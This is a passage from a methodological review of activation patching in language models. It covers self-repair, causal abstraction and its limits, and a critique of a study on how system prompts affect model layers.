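A model can sometimes compensate for a removed component without a backup head. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If a block cancels a quarter of what earlier layers add, removing 4 units also removes 1 unit of cancellation, so the net loss is 3. The final normalization can also compensate, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a contribution shortens the vector from 5 to 4, normalization makes each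 remaining contribution a quarter larger than it would have been without the removal.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, so multiplying every score by the same factor can't correct for it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats redundancy, as in the OR circuits described earlier, as a general problem for counterfactual tests. A component's effect can also be too weak to detect when the component is patched alone. When Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for information about the order of the names, a direction in the output of the whole layer 8 attention block flipped about 48% of answers, while a direction in any single head's output flipped none.

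The other problem Mueller raises is that one component can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 with the instruction and 0 without it, and the model answers in French whenever the value exceeds 1. Removing a head's contribution lowers the neuron to 2, so the head affects the neuron, but the model still answers in French. Testing each connection separately would suggest that the head affects the answer "froid", and only a test of the complete route would show that it doesn't.

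To support a negative conclusion, an experimenter should patch in both directions, include likely substitutes, and measure the direct effect with later components frozen. They should also show that a patch elsewhere works in the same setup, to confirm that the experiment can detect an effect. The sample also has to be large enough. If none of 10 independent patches flips the answer, the true flip rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

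### "This is how the model normally does it"

Finding a site where patching changes the output isn't enough to show that the model follows a particular procedure. The experimenter also has to describe the procedure, such as "identify the requested language, then look up the word", and show that the model's internal states play the roles of its variables. Researchers call this relationship causal abstraction. To test it, they choose a map between internal states and variables, then check whether swapping a state between runs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the procedure.

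In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. This test is therefore meaningless if the map is unrestricted. Most studies use only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

An unrestricted map can succeed too easily, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that after the final layer, the last position holds only the finished answer. The map labels the four possible states as follows.

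| State holds | Language label | Question label |
|---|---|---|
| froid | French | opposite of hot |
| petit | French | opposite of big |
| cold | English | opposite of hot |
| small | English | opposite of big |

The final layer's states encode only words, but the map can make the layer appear to keep the language separate from the question. To "patch the language" from the "petit" run into the "cold" run, the map looks up the labels "French" and "opposite of hot" in its table and returns the state for "froid". Every such swap works because the table, not the states, supplies the structure.

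A linear map with a separate direction for language would be harder to fit, because the change from "cold" to "froid" would have to be the same as the change from "small" to "petit". But Sutter and colleagues point out that without the linearity constraint, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. A lookup table would fail on new questions, though a powerful enough map might learn to translate and do the task for the model.

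Copying a whole activation requires no fitted map, so the proof doesn't directly undermine ordinary patching. But researchers still have a similar freedom in how they describe the result. For example, the vector that Thavarasa and Sukumar patched may carry either a truth value or the number itself.

The experimenter should also check how the model reaches the patched answer, because unnatural states and interaction effects can both produce a convincing output through an unusual mechanism. Experimenters can detect this by comparing the later components active in the patched run with those active on ordinary prompts, as Variengien and Winsor did.

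### A test of system prompts in 17 models

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) apply patching to system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their 20 system prompts included personas, output formats, subject areas, safety rules and minimal instructions such as "You are an AI."

They first measured how much each system prompt changed each layer by comparing activations with and without the prompt on 100 general queries. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1, and counted a layer as affected if its average score was below 0.95. Under identical conditions, the score averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the average, which is well outside the noise, though they state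 300.

To test whether the affected layers caused the change in behaviour, they ran the model with a system prompt and replaced activations with those from a run without one. They did this for the five most affected layers and, as a control, the five least affected. On 10 coding queries per model, they measured the share of output lines that looked like code, using signs such as brackets, indentation and Python keywords. With $\delta$ for the change in this share after patching, a model passed if

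$$|\delta_{\text{affected}}| > |\delta_{\text{unaffected}}| + 0.01.$$

Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the affected layers changed the share by more than 0.42, and patching the control layers changed it by less than 0.03.

The control layers make this test too easy. Usama and Chang chose layers whose activations were almost the same in both runs, so patching them could hardly change the output. A high CKA score doesn't strictly guarantee similar activations, because CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, but in their data larger changes generally came with lower scores. A fairer control would make an equally large change to the same layers, for example by patching in activations from an unrelated system prompt of the same length.

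The margin is also very small. If each reply has 20 lines, changing two lines across all ten replies would move the average by 0.01. Because the test uses absolute values, a patch that wrecks the reply can pass as easily as one that removes the system prompt's influence. The reported direction is also unclear, because Usama and Chang describe the large changes as lower compliance with the requested format, but a positive $\delta$ in their formula means that the patched reply contains more code. To establish that a patch removes the system prompt's influence, they would need to show that the patched reply resembles the one without a system prompt.

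The paper doesn't explain how prompts of different lengths were aligned. Matching positions from the start would overwrite parts of the system prompt with activations from the query, which could damage the output at any layer where the runs differ. The paper also doesn't say whether patching continued while the model wrote its reply. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the model lost the instruction or the patch caused general damage.

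Only SmolLM2-1.7B failed, and Usama and Chang attribute this to its small number of affected layers. Its overall average was below the threshold in just one of 24 layers, but Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed with just one of 28. In both models, most of the five "affected" layers did not meet the study's definition.

Usama and Chang also infer that models encode safety instructions without deeply acting on them. Probes identified the type of system prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%, but safety prompts affected an average of 7.3% of layers, compared with 50.3% for personas. However, the queries covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and general instructions, and following "Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information" would usually not change the answers to such queries. A model that uses the instruction could therefore show little difference. The patching test doesn't address this,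 because it measures code.

The probes also had only 19 system prompts to learn from. If the training and test sets shared prompts, the probes could have learned to recognize particular sentences rather than the type of instruction. Testing them on paraphrases would show which they had learned.

### Longer replies, repeated samples and other models

A patch that changes the first word can't show whether the model uses the instruction again later. With "Limit all responses to exactly 3 sentences", one of Usama and Chang's prompts, the important point comes after the third sentence, when the model either stops or continues. An experimenter could give the instructed and uninstructed runs the same three sentences and patch there, so that only the instruction could explain a difference between the runs.

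For a single next token, the model gives exact probabilities and no sampling is necessary. For whole replies, an experimenter may need several samples per prompt. With $m$ prompts and $k$ replies to each, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{reply}}^2}{mk}.$$

More replies per prompt reduce only the variation between replies to the same prompt. Always choosing the most probable token, as Usama and Chang did, removes that variation but leaves the variation between prompts. Different wordings of an instruction add another level of variation, so scores should appear separately for each wording.

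Patching also requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can patch models with public weights but not models they can reach only through a text interface. The developers of closed models could run the same experiments, but until someone does, applying a result from Llama or Qwen to a closed model is an extrapolation. Even open models differ from one another. By Usama and Chang's measure, the sharpest effect of a system prompt came in the first 6% of layers in Mistral-7B and in the last 6% in OLMo-2-7B. Their largest model has 72 billion parameters, and they caution against extending their results to much larger ones.

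The table gives the minimum evidence for the main claims a patching study might make about an instruction.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model stores the instruction at this site | A patch or probe distinguishes the instruction on new questions and in new wordings, and doesn't respond in the same way to text that only mentions the topic |
| The model uses this site | Replacing the activation in an instructed run moves the answer towards the uninstructed one, and an equally large control patch doesn't |
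| The model doesn't use this site | Patches in both directions have no effect, alone or together with likely substitutes; the direct effect is also near zero; and a patch elsewhere works |
| The model normally follows the instruction this way | The proposed route accounts for most of the effect on new prompts, rival descriptions fail, and later components behave as they do without a patch |
| Editing this site will control the behaviour | The edit works on new prompts and leaves unrelated behaviour intact |
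| The result applies to long replies | Patches at later points have the same effect when both runs contain the same text so far |
| The result applies to another model | The experiment gives the same result in that model |
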